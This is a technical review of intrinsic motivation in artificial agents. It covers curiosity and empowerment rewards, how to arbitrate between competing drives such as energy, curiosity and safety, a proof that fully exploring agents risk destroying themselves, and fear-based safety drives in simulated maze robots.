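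The agent samples goals in proportion to this number, except for a share chosen at random, which shrinks from 100 to 20 per cent during training. Gaven and colleagues tested the agent in Little-Zoo, a text-based world they designed so that goals fall into hidden families. The agent mastered all the goals, while earlier methods failed unless an expert had grouped the goals for them. Little-Zoo suits the method because goals with similar wording there usually require similar skills.

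Gaven and colleagues supplied the set of goals, but some language-model agents invent their own tasks. *HERAKLES* (2025) adapts MAGELLAN for agents that can pursue several goals in one episode, and estimates progress only from the agent's current situation. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes self-improving agents in general as following much the same cycle of sampling goals, attempting them, evaluating the results and updating the agent.

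### Twenty motivations and nine fruit flies

Engineers usually judge a curious agent by how well it later performs a task. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) instead asked which kind of intrinsic motivation makes an agent most like a real animal.

Their standard was a 2023 experiment by Brezovec and colleagues, who recorded brain activity in nine fruit flies. Each fly had no task and walked on a floating ball in the dark with its head fixed in place. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

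Kutscher and colleagues built agents with a detailed simulated fly body. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose one of seven ready-made movements: walk forward, turn left or right, turn hard left or hard right, stop, or groom. Each agent learned from one of 20 intrinsic rewards and nothing else. Seven of the rewards were based on prediction, including prediction error and learning progress. Three were for visiting varied states, and ten were for competence, including four kinds of empowerment.

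Each agent made 50 million decisions, equivalent to about 58 days of walking, in arenas with smells and obstacles. Kutscher and colleagues then stopped its learning and put it on a simulated ball, without sight or smell, for nine 30-minute runs to match the nine flies. They trained a simple classifier to predict the direction of each turn from the agent's internal activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and did the same with the flies' brain activity. Another classifier used only the recent speed and turning of the agent or fly. The scores average the accuracy for left and right turns, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

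| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-progress | 60.3% | 72.4% |

Kutscher and colleagues judged DIAYN the best match. The name stands for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each training episode, the program gives the agent one of 50 numbered *skills* at random. A second network tries to guess the number from what the agent senses, and the agent's reward is:

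reward = ln(probability the network gives to the correct skill) + ln 50

The reward is zero when the network does no better than chance, giving the correct answer a probability of 1/50, and rises to about 3.9 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 1. The agent therefore learns 50 ways of moving that are easy to tell apart.

Which algorithm best matches the flies depends on which similarities matter most. Never Give Up, which rewards novelty, came closer than DIAYN to the flies' 66.5 per cent. Kutscher and colleagues preferred DIAYN, partly because its internal activity was about 1.1 times as informative as its recent movement, the same ratio as in the flies. DIAYN's runs also varied about as much as the flies did, with some turning mostly left and others mostly right.

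Many of the other motivations produced behaviour unlike a fly's. Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. One of the empowerment agents turned right about 500 times a minute and never turned left. The γ-progress agent, which sought learning progress, made 97 per cent of its turns to the left. Learning progress did not produce fly-like wandering in this experiment, though it may be a good way to choose what to practise.

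DIAYN's score of 82.1 per cent is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. The agent kept the same skill for a whole 30-minute run, and the classifier was trained on some turns from each run and tested on others. If one skill turns mostly left, the classifier can predict turns by identifying the skill, without detecting any plan to turn. The agent's raw body signals alone gave 79.1 per cent, so its internal activity added only 3 percentage points.

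The flies' score has a similar problem. Based on the published counts, a classifier given only each fly's identity could score about 63 per cent, close to the 66.5 per cent from brain activity, because some flies turned mostly one way. One turned left 140 times and right only twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Brezovec and colleagues attribute part of the difference between flies to how each one sat on the ball, so some of the variety that DIAYN matched may come from the equipment.

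The ranking of the 20 motivations is also provisional. Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so luck could have affected the order. They simplified several of the algorithms, and most of the networks that computed the rewards had only 245 rounds of learning, which may have been too few for motivations that depend on accurate predictions. In an earlier study of simulated zebrafish, several of the same researchers found that a different approach, exploration based on a model of the world, predicted the animals' behaviour and brain activity.

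The experiment also has little to do with choosing goals, because the program assigned DIAYN's skills to the agent at random. Gaven and colleagues cite more relevant evidence that people monitor their learning progress when they are free to choose what to learn.

### Camping on a toy

Empowerment avoids the noise trap, because an agent's actions have no effect on static. It has a different weakness, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A dial with 16 settings that the agent can select at will gives it log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of empowerment, twice as much as the middle of the grid. The agent could spend its life turning the dial. It could get just as much empowerment by writing random symbols in a notebook. Two agents could keep each other's empowerment high by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each replied predictably.

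An agent that looks only one step ahead can also miss control it has. In another of Belikov's examples, an agent presses one of two buttons, then presses one again, and a signal appears only if the two presses were different. The first press has no visible effect, and knowing the second doesn't help predict the signal without knowing the first. Each press alone therefore has an empowerment of zero, but together they determine the signal and carry 1 bit. Looking further ahead solves this but quickly becomes impractical, since an agent with four actions has over a million possible ten-action sequences.

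Novelty rewards can fail even without noise. Some programs rescale novelty scores within each batch of recent experience, so the most novel episode always gets a high score. If the agent's behaviour becomes increasingly repetitive, this rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain. The agent keeps earning high rewards while it explores less and less.

DIAYN has a trivial solution. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a circular room and has to make its skills distinguishable. It can divide the room into wedges and take one small step into a different wedge for each skill. The second network can then identify every skill, although the agent has hardly left the centre. Adding more skills only makes the wedges thinner. Belikov suggests adding a reward for novelty to drive the agent outwards.

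DIAYN also gives an agent no way to decide which skill to use next. Belikov proposes an experiment with two levels to address this. The upper level would choose a target situation that is reachable and informative, and keep it for several steps. The lower level would earn a reward for getting closer:

reward = distance to the target before the step − distance after it

This is close to how CURIOUS works, except that the agent would learn its own description of possible targets.

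Belikov doubts that any change to the agent alone can stop it from staying with one toy indefinitely. People enjoy video games too, but they eventually have to stop and eat. Belikov therefore proposes making every action use energy, and making the agent's movements weaker and less predictable as its energy runs down. A tired agent would have less control over the dial, so its empowerment would fall and it would have a reason to look for food. It would not need a separate hunger drive, which may conflict with its curiosity.

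Whether the remedy works would depend on where things are. If the dial were next to the charging station, the robot could turn it, charge and turn it again indefinitely. Other agents might compete for the dial or disturb it, but Belikov notes that they could also each settle on a toy. Belikov plans to test the idea in a simulated world of predators and prey, measuring how long the agents spend on toys, how much ground they cover and how low their energy falls before they start to hunt.

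## How does an agent choose between competing motivations?

Suppose a household robot is in the hall with a low battery. Its charging station is 4 metres to its left, and a parcel it has never seen before is 4 metres to its right. The open top of a staircase is between the robot and the parcel, 1 metre from the robot. The table shows how much each motivation would gain or lose from three possible goals, on a scale the designer chose.

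| Motivation | Being at the charger | Being at the parcel | Being farther from the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With *fixed priority*, the designer ranks the motivations, and the highest-ranked active one controls the robot. If safety comes first, energy second and curiosity last, the robot backs away from the stairs, charges, and only then approaches the parcel. It never reaches the parcel if the only route passes the stairs. Rodney Brooks's 1986 *subsumption architecture* similarly lets urgent behaviours block others. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, object that such blocking prevents a robot from serving two needs at once. For example, the robot would not favour a charging station from which it could also see the parcel.

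If the *strongest drive wins*, the robot heads for the parcel, because curiosity has the highest value in the table, 0.6. This rule doesn't account for how much the choice would set back the other motivations. Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, defend a similar rule for two motivations, in which the agent follows curiosity when information is worth more than reward and otherwise seeks reward. They prove that this rule gives optimal solutions to the problems they define. A designer who used it in the hall would still have to subtract the danger of the stairs from the value of the information.

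A *weighted sum* adds gains and losses together, as CLARION's balance of interests does. With equal weights, the robot goes to the charger, which has the highest total. But if the designer weights curiosity above 1.5, the robot chooses the parcel despite the stairs. The designer has to choose the weights in advance, without knowing every situation the robot will meet.

### Keeping the values apart

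A learning agent can add up the rewards from its different motivations and learn one value for each action, or it can learn a separate value for each action under each motivation and add these up when it chooses. With the numbers in the table, both methods would send the robot to the charger, but they differ in how the robot learns and in what happens when one of its needs changes.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a single-network agent with a modular one in a simulated grid with a different resource in each corner. Each agent had four internal variables, one for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had set points of 5. The single network learned from the combined fall in all four deficits. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one variable, and took the action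 with the highest total value across the four. Both agents had about 1.1 million adjustable parameters and learned for 30,000 steps.

The single network did better the longer it acted at random at the start. The four networks needed almost no random action to match or outperform the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network explores while another is in control. When the agent goes to the water because it is thirsty, the food network receives input from a new part of the grid.

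Halfway through another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one variable at 20, a level the agents had never experienced. The four networks kept the other three variables stable, but the single network did not. Part of the reason may be the reward formula, in which the combined drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. With one deviation stuck at 15, correcting a shortage of 1 in another variable reduces the drive by only about 0.002, compared with 1 if the other three variables were at their set points. The single network therefore had almost no reward signal left to learn from. Adding up squared deviations, without the square root, would have avoided this even with one network.

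Separate networks also have a weakness, because each one estimates the future as if it will choose all the later actions. In the hall, the energy network's estimate would be based on the robot going on to the charger, and the curiosity network's estimate on the robot going on to the parcel. Adding the estimates can therefore overrate a step that keeps both possibilities open. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the simple sum with another learning agent that adjusts the weight of each drive. Yoshida and colleagues report that a later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), also found advantages for separate networks in complex environments.

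### Can a designer just add curiosity to the reward?

Designers commonly make a learning agent curious by adding a curiosity reward to its task reward. Al-Husaini and Rolf argue against this because the agent learns a mixture of the two that can't be separated. With any fixed weights on the two rewards, enough novelty can make up for any shortage of energy.

Their alternative, C-MORE, estimates the future reward for each objective separately and combines the estimates with a formula that penalises shortfalls steeply. For energy and curiosity, it could be:

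score = −e^(−(energy value − 5)) − e^(−curiosity value)

The constant 5 in C-MORE gives energy priority until its expected future reward reaches about 5. Suppose going to the charger has an energy value of 6 and a curiosity value of 1, while going to the parcel has values of 1 and 9. Simple addition gives 7 for the charger and 10 for the parcel, so the robot goes to the parcel. C-MORE gives about −0.7 for the charger and −54.6 for the parcel, so the robot goes to the charger.

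Once the robot has plenty of energy, the choice can change. Suppose staying at the charger is worth 10 for energy and 1 for curiosity, while exploring is worth 7 and 4. Adding the values gives a tie at 11, but C-MORE gives −0.37 for staying and −0.15 for exploring, so the robot explores. Unlike a strict ranking, the formula lets curiosity influence the choice while the robot still needs some energy.

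Al-Husaini and Rolf tested both methods in two grids, one 7 by 7 squares and the other 7 by 20. The agent had to maintain its energy and physical health, and also earned a curiosity reward for going to squares it had rarely visited. In some tests, they combined energy and health into a single objective. Each test had ten runs of 100,000 steps. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent's reward total for a need was significantly below zero.

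| Grid | Need | Curiosity added to reward | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | energy and health combined | 44% | 1% |
| Small | energy | 97% | 2% |
| Small | health | 7% | 1% |
| Large | energy and health combined | 91% | 2% |
| Large | energy | 97% | 10% |
| Large | health | 58% | 2% |

C-MORE achieved this without exploring noticeably less. In the small grid, it found the best squares faster and more consistently.

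The size of the gap probably depends partly on the numbers the designers chose. The curiosity reward could reach almost 8 per step, while a move used only 0.1 units of energy. Al-Husaini and Rolf do not report trying other weights for the simple sum. A lower weight on curiosity might have helped, but the basic problem would remain because the same weight would have to suit both a full battery and an empty one.

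### Dithering

An agent that always serves its most urgent need can switch between needs so often that it meets none of them. Gaudl and Bryson (2014), in *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, call this *dithering*, which they describe as spending more time moving between goals than usefully pursuing them. Dithering in action is analogous to thrashing in planning.

Suppose a robot needs electricity and water for mopping, and the two supplies are ten steps apart. Each need starts at 25 and rises by 1 per step, or falls by 5 per step while the robot is serving it. If the robot always serves the larger need, it leaves each supply after one or two steps, because by then the other need is larger. These stops are too short to make up for the ten-step trips, so both needs grow by about 6 with every trip until the robot runs out of electricity or water. If it stays at each supply until that need reaches zero,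 it settles into a cycle in which neither need rises much above 25.

Gaudl and Bryson call this kind of hysteresis a *latch*. A latch can make an agent too persistent. If someone carries the robot away from its charger when the battery is at 80 per cent, a strict latch sends it back to finish charging. In *Flexible Latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe the problem as a balance between responsiveness and persistence. Their flexible latch lets an interrupted agent choose again if its need is no longer urgent enough to start the goal. Gaudl and Bryson report that this is more efficient than a strict latch because the agent drops goals that are neither urgent nor convenient.

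Gaudl and Bryson's own remedy, ERGo, gives each goal an activation that rises over time. The goal with the highest activation controls the agent, and its activation then rises faster than the others', so it is harder to displace. When the agent achieves the goal, its activation drops back to the starting level. If waiting goals gain 1 per step and the active goal gains 1.5, the active goal's lead grows by 0.5 per step. An urgent goal can catch up because its activation is multiplied at each step rather than increased by a fixed amount. With a multiplier of 1.5, it would go from 20 to 30 to 45 in two steps.

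Gaudl and Bryson illustrate the need for ERGo with a guard in a computer game who leaves a burning door to chase a thief, then returns to patrolling because the signal about the fire has expired. With ERGo, the goal of putting out the fire would keep gaining activation during the chase. They found that ERGo outperformed flexible latching in a game-like simulation. However, activation mainly measures how long a goal has waited, so a robot with a nearly full battery would eventually go to charge anyway unless its designer stopped the charging goal from gaining activation.

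An agent also needs a limit on how persistently it pursues a goal. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, says that people switch goals when they have achieved the current one, when something blocks it, when they notice a cue for something more important, or when they tire of suppressing other goals. Muraven thinks artificial agents need something like this fatigue too, because without it they might pursue a goal to excess.

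### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

Any remedy for dithering makes an agent slower to abandon a goal, so a bad choice does more harm. O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, argues that the human brain deals with this by valuing goals differently before and after it commits to one. While people are choosing, they cautiously weigh benefits against effort and risk. Once they are pursuing a goal, they focus mainly on progress towards it, sometimes so much that they neglect other needs. O'Reilly thinks the caution exists because of the commitment that follows.

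This would explain procrastination. Someone who has to write an overdue report compares it with easier tasks that offer quicker rewards, and keeps choosing them. A deadline raises the value of the report until the person chooses it instead. Once they start, the work often seems less unpleasant than expected, because the brain now values progress. The same mechanism would explain why people keep playing a video game they no longer enjoy.

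The account suggests two calculations for the robot in the hall. Before it commits to the parcel, it should consider everything the trip will require, including climbing the stairs and the charge it will need to get back. After it sets off, small changes in the battery reading should not make it turn back. It needs both calculations because it might dither if it used the first throughout, and it would pursue almost anything it noticed if it used the second from the start.

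Burk and Averbeck (2026), in *Consensus across limbic areas predicts motivational disengagement*, found that animals stopped engaging with a task even when the reward they expected had not changed. The animals' brain activity suggested that engagement and disengagement are distinct states that expected reward influences but does not determine.

In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) had people choose repeatedly between goals that each took many steps to complete. People gave too much weight to the progress they had already made, even when another goal was more likely to succeed. This supports O'Reilly's view that progress keeps people committed, but it also makes the two phases harder to separate, since past progress affected the choice itself. A designer could copy the caution without this bias, for example by giving the current goal a bonus that does not grow with the effort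 already spent.

### Blending the goals

A robot can blend the movements that would serve different goals instead of picking a single goal at each moment. Suppose the robot in the hall is pulled towards each goal in proportion to its distance from that goal, with a fixed weight of 0.3 for the charger and 0.5 for the parcel. It starts moving right, towards the parcel. The parcel's pull then weakens and the charger's grows, until the two cancel out 1 metre from where the robot started, at the top of the stairs. Blending can therefore leave a robot in a dangerous place without reaching either goal, even when both goals are in safe places.

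Reverdy, Vasilopoulos and Koditschek (2021), in *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks*, avoid getting stuck in this way by letting the weights change as the robot moves. Each task has a *vector field*, a rule that gives a direction and speed for every position. The robot's motion command is the weighted sum of these fields. For two goals in an open space, this is:

velocity = m₁ × (goal 1 − position) + m₂ × (goal 2 − position)

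The weights m₁ and m₂ and an undecided share, u, always add up to 1. If u is 1, the robot stands still. Each weight depends on the value of its task, v, which measures how urgent the task is. For goal 1, the rule is:

rate of change of m₁ = v₁u + v₁m₁u − m₁/v₁ − σm₁m₂

The rule comes from a model of how honeybee swarms choose a nest site. Its terms represent bees that commit to a site on their own, bees recruited by others, bees that give up on a site, and bees that signal supporters of a rival site to stop. In the robot, the last term makes the goals suppress each other with strength σ. If σ is 10 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, suppression reduces each weight at a rate of 1.8. That is three times the larger weight but six times the smaller one, so the weaker goal's weight shrinks proportionally faster.

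The value of each task follows the robot's distance from its goal:

ε × rate of change of v₁ = gain × distance to goal 1 − v₁

A small ε makes the value follow the distance quickly. When the robot approaches goal 1, v₁ falls and v₂ rises, so the weight shifts to goal 2 and the robot turns round. The reverse happens as it approaches goal 2.

Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, had already analysed when this alternation is reliable. If the gain is too low, the robot can deadlock halfway between the goals. They prove that a stable cycle exists if σ is above 6, ε is small enough and the gain is high enough. In this cycle, the robot keeps alternating and returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance. In their version, value follows half the squared distance and the goals are two units apart. With σ at 8 and values that follow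 distance instantly, the robot changes from deadlock to alternation at a gain of about 10.9.

The theorem covers two goals and a point robot that can move in any direction without obstacles. It also relies on a conjecture about the stability of the cycle, which Reverdy and Koditschek supported with simulations but did not prove. In *Multi-Agent Recurrent Rendezvous Using Drive-Based Motivation*, Thompson and Reverdy (2021) extended the approach to several robots that repeatedly meet. Their simulations showed more complex behaviour, possibly a pattern that stays within bounds but never exactly repeats.

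Reverdy and colleagues tested the two-goal version on real robots. The Minitaur, a four-legged robot, alternated between two radio beacons indoors and in a public park, with no obstacles in either place. On the grass, its movements were harder to predict and its path was irregular, but it kept switching between the beacons. The Turtlebot, a wheeled robot, alternated between beacons in a room with obstacles. It used a laser scanner to find the free space around it and steered towards the point in that space closest to its blended target. In two other tests, one with obstacles and one without, the Turtlebot went to whichever beacon a noisy signal indicated.

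These tests suggest that the method can work outside the theorem's assumptions, but Reverdy and colleagues describe typical runs and give no success rates. They did not test the legged robot with obstacles. In the obstacle test of alternation, the wheeled robot turned back about 2 metres from the beacons. That may be close enough for a patrol, but a robot that turns back 2 metres from its charger will run out of power. For charging, the task's value would have to depend on the battery rather than the distance, and the theorem does not cover that case.

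Reverdy and colleagues also argue that blending helps a robot act before it is certain. In 1,000 simulated trials with a very noisy signal, a blending robot went to the correct goal 59.7 per cent of the time and took an average of 165.6 units of time. They calculated that a robot that waited until it was 60 per cent sure would need 405.5 units to decide and about 3 more to travel. The blending robot's early start, which they credit for the saving, can save no more than the travel time of about 3 units. The waiting robot also uses the fastest possible test for a given accuracy, so something else in the comparison must explain the rest of the difference.

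### Can an agent explore too thoroughly?

A designer might want a guarantee that a curious agent will eventually learn to act as well as possible in any environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this guarantee is dangerous. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard allows for past mistakes, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken a wheel meets it by doing as well as a robot with a broken wheel can.

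Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the real environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacity, because an agent that can act freely in the real world will normally have some way to destroy itself.

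The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything, over and over. Suppose the household robot has driven off the top of the stairs 100 times, survived each time, and decides never to do it again. There is a possible world that matches everything the robot has seen, but in which the 101st fall leads to maximum reward forever. The robot's guarantee has to hold in that world too, so the robot cannot rule out another fall. The same reasoning applies after any number of falls, as long as the robot keeps getting opportunities to fall again.

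If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the robot, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it. With a 1 per cent chance each time, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. A weaker guarantee, which requires the agent to perform optimally only on average over time, leads to a similar result. The agent may then still have opportunities to destroy itself, but they become rare.

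Much work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. This is reasonable in a game that restarts, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase and break. The theorem also does not apply to a curious robot that practises goals from a fixed list, or drops a goal when it stops making progress, because such a robot is not guaranteed to behave optimally in every possible world and does not have to try everything.

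An agent can also escape by weighing the likely benefit of exploring against the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1 per cent. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may miss a later reward as a result, which is why it lacks the guarantee.

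Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls towards zero. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online summary of the work, gives the practical advice more bluntly: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Mentee's safety still depends on its mentor, who could destroy it by driving it too close to the stairs.

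## Which goals does a safety motivation produce?

The goals a safety motivation gives a robot depend on which of at least four aims its designers mean by "safety." Such a motivation might, for example, keep a curious robot off the stairs.

| Aim | What activates it | A goal it could give a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding damage | a danger to the robot | being farther from the top of the stairs |
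| Seeking shelter | an exposed or unfamiliar position | being in the corner behind the sofa |
| Recovering after failure | an action that goes wrong | being stopped, with a message sent to its owner |
| Keeping people safe | a danger to someone else | being between a toddler and the stairs |

These aims can conflict. If a toddler crawls towards the stairs, a robot that only avoids damage stays away, while one that protects people goes closer. A robot wedged under a wardrobe is sheltered but needs to recover.

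Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, mention both harm to people and harm to the agent. A domestic robot might injure a child or damage its own expensive hardware. A designer who prevents only hardware damage could end up with a robot that still knocks children over.

MADbot's Safety motivation starts recovery only after an action has failed. Recovery can also begin before a failure. Lipton and colleagues describe an earlier method, from 2008, in which one component detects unsafe states and a backup policy steers the agent out of them.

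A robot's shelter can be an open space. In *Robotic Comfort Zones*, Likhachev and Arkin base a robot's comfort on the familiarity of its situation, its working conditions, and the amount and location of available resources. A robot with this motivation might return to a large open room because it knows the room well and there is a charger in it.

Animals also seem to investigate possible dangers. *Adaptation to potential threat* (Woody and Szechtman, 2011) argues that a special motivational system evolved for unlikely but grave dangers. Subtle hints of a threat activate this system, and the animal then looks for more information and takes precautions. A household robot with such a system could generate the goal of finding out whether a cable is frayed before driving over it. This resembles curiosity, except that the robot would have no interest in a cable that couldn't be dangerous.

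### A maze robot that makes its own map

Martin Butz, Elshad Shirinov and Kevin Reif developed a simulated robot with the sheltering kind of safety motivation. *Motivated TGNG* (Butz and Reif, 2010) gives the full algorithm. The robot starts with no map of its maze and builds one from linked nodes. Each node stores the sensor readings from one place, and each link stores the movement that took the robot from one node to the next.

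At every step, the robot finds the node whose stored readings are closest to what it senses now. It also updates a running error, which is half the previous error plus half the current mismatch between those readings and what it senses. When the error exceeds 5, the robot adds a node for its current location. For example, if the error starts at 0 and the mismatch is 4, then 6, then 8, the error rises to 2, then 4, then 6, and the robot adds a node at the third step.

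If the robot reaches a node it already has, it adjusts that node's stored readings by 5 per cent towards the current ones. It also creates or updates the link from the node it has just left. It deletes any link it hasn't used in about 100 visits to the link's starting node.

TGNG (time-growing neural gas) links places that the robot visits one after the other, even if their sensor readings are very different. This let the robot map mazes where teleporters moved it instantly from one part to another. But the robot recognises a place only by its readings, so it could confuse two identical rooms.

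The robot uses the map to find its way to a goal. Butz, Reif and Herbort, in *Bridging the Gap*, describe how an earlier version did this. The goal node receives an activity, which spreads backwards along the links until every node settles at:

activity = max(the node's own activity as a goal, γ × the highest activity among the nodes it leads to)

In the motivated version, γ is 0.99. If a node with food has an activity of 1, the activity is 0.99 one link away, 0.90 ten links away and 0.61 fifty links away. The robot reaches the food by repeatedly moving to the neighbouring node with the highest activity. Hunger, fear and curiosity each spread their own activity over the same map, and the program then combines the three.

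### Two types of drive

*Distinction between types of motivations* (Shirinov and Butz, 2009) calls the robot's hunger a *location-based* drive and its fear a *characteristics-based* drive. Hunger activates the nodes where the robot remembers finding food. Fear activates any node whose sensor readings have a certain property, even if nothing has ever happened to the robot there.

The robot's hunger depends on a reservoir that holds 1 when full and loses 0.002 per step, so it is empty after 500 steps. The robot refills it by coming within 4 units of a food source. The food then disappears and returns to the same place 1,000 steps later. A robot that knew only one source would therefore spend at least half its time with an empty reservoir.

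If the robot reaches a remembered source and finds no food, it inhibits that memory, which gives it a reason to try other sources. With the published settings, the inhibition takes about 14,000 steps to fall by half, far longer than the food takes to return.

A characteristics-based drive can evaluate a place the first time the robot senses it. Suppose the owner of a household robot moves a bookcase, which creates a new nook and uncovers a socket. If the robot's fear were characteristics-based, it could shelter in the nook at once, but if its hunger were location-based, it would ignore the socket until it had happened to charge there. But a misleading characteristic can cause mistakes wherever it appears. For example, a robot that judges safety by enclosure would shelter in an unlit fireplace.

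In *The Scared Robot*, Butz and Pedersen (2009) gave a simulated robot arm the same two types of drive. One drew the arm to a goal location, and the other partly competed with the first. Butz and Pedersen hoped such drives would help robots interact safely with people.

### Which five distances?

The robot's fear depends on how secure each place is, which it calculates as:

security = max(1 − 0.0045 × distance, 0)

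Butz and Reif say that the distance is a sum of five distances, but they don't say which five. The robot in *Bridging the Gap* could sense the distance to the nearest wall in eight evenly spaced directions. Butz and Reif call the sum "distmin", which suggests that it adds the five shortest of these eight distances.

Geometry supports this reading, since five of the eight directions lead straight into a wall when a robot is in a corner. The table shows the values the formula would give for a very small robot in an empty square room 40 units across.

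| Position | Five shortest distances | Sum | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a corner | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway along a wall | 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 | 40 | 0.82 |
| In the centre | 20, 20, 20, 20, 28 | 108 | 0.51 |

Security therefore rises near walls and is highest in corners. It reaches zero only when the five distances add up to more than 222 units, an average of over 44 each. If the distances were measured in five fixed directions instead, security would depend on which wall the robot was near.

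The formula contains nothing about damage. A real robot that stayed this close to walls would also need a way to avoid hitting them.

### Food in the open or an empty shelter?

The program combines the three activities at each node in a weighted average:

value = (w_h × h + w_f × f + w_c × c) ÷ (w_h + w_f + w_c)

Here h, f and c are the node's activities for hunger, fear and curiosity, and the weights are the current strengths of the three drives. A high f means the node would satisfy a fearful robot, not that the node is dangerous.

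Suppose the robot has to choose between an open place with food and a sheltered place without any. The activities in this example are invented.

| Place | Hunger | Fear | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with food | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sheltered | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the robot is hungry, its weights might be 0.8 for hunger, 0.5 for fear and 0.1 for curiosity:

open place = (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 1.4 = 0.59

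sheltered place = (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 1.4 = 0.50

The robot goes to the food. After it has eaten, the weight of hunger might drop to 0.1 while the others stay the same:

open place = (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.29

sheltered place = (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.70

The robot now goes to the shelter. Its fear stays at 0.5, so it leaves the shelter only because it has become hungrier. The choice changes when the weight of hunger passes about 0.58.

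Butz and Reif set the priority of hunger at 1, fear at 0.5 and curiosity at 0.1. They made hunger's priority twice fear's so that a sufficiently hungry robot would always look for food first, provided it knew where some was.

Curiosity has the lowest priority but can still override the other two drives. At each node, the robot has to try all eight directions once before the combined values guide its movement. A frightened robot in the middle of an unfamiliar room therefore explores before it hides. When Butz and Reif removed this rule, the robot could not learn the maze reliably. The rule is harmless in their maze, but in a house it might send the robot down the stairs.

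### Wall-following and hiding

Shirinov and Butz tried several ways of combining hunger and fear in simulation. They report that the most suitable combination made the robot follow walls and hide, although they had not programmed either behaviour directly. This is probably because the security formula gives places along a wall a higher value than open places, and corners a higher value still. In a further simulation, with several food dispensers, they found that curiosity and inhibiting recently visited places could improve the robot's chances of survival.

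Some of the wall-following may result from collisions rather than fear. In the maze that Butz and Reif describe, a robot that runs into a wall slides along it, so even a robot with no fear might spend some time following walls.

Butz and Reif tested the robot in five mazes, from an empty room to a complicated maze with teleporters, and did ten runs for each setting. They report the robot's success at reaching 72 goals. Butz and colleagues also used 72 goals in the earlier study, where they tested going from each of nine locations to every other.

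With suitable settings, the robot learned to reach all 72 goals in the first complex maze within 500,000 steps. It did almost as well when Butz and Reif added random errors to its movements, even when these were typically 2.5 times the length of a step. Sensor errors caused more trouble, and when they were typically larger than 1 unit, the robot created many nodes for the same place and the program became unacceptably slow. The robot also did better when it briefly inhibited nodes it had just visited and links that had failed to take it where it intended, because this stopped it from going in circles.

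These tests are good evidence that the map works, but little evidence about the safety motivation. Butz and Reif did not vary the strength of fear, and nothing in their mazes could hurt the robot. Shirinov and Butz describe their robot as keeping itself as safe as possible, but it was safe only by the standard of its own drive. A better test would include a predator or a falling object and compare how often robots with and without fear came to harm.

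### Fear learned from catastrophes

A designer can also let an agent learn which situations are dangerous. Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear* because they noticed that learning agents repeat disastrous mistakes. Their agents used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it has few new experiences of the disaster to learn from, so the network gradually forgets and the agent repeats the mistake. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the agent forgets the penalty too.

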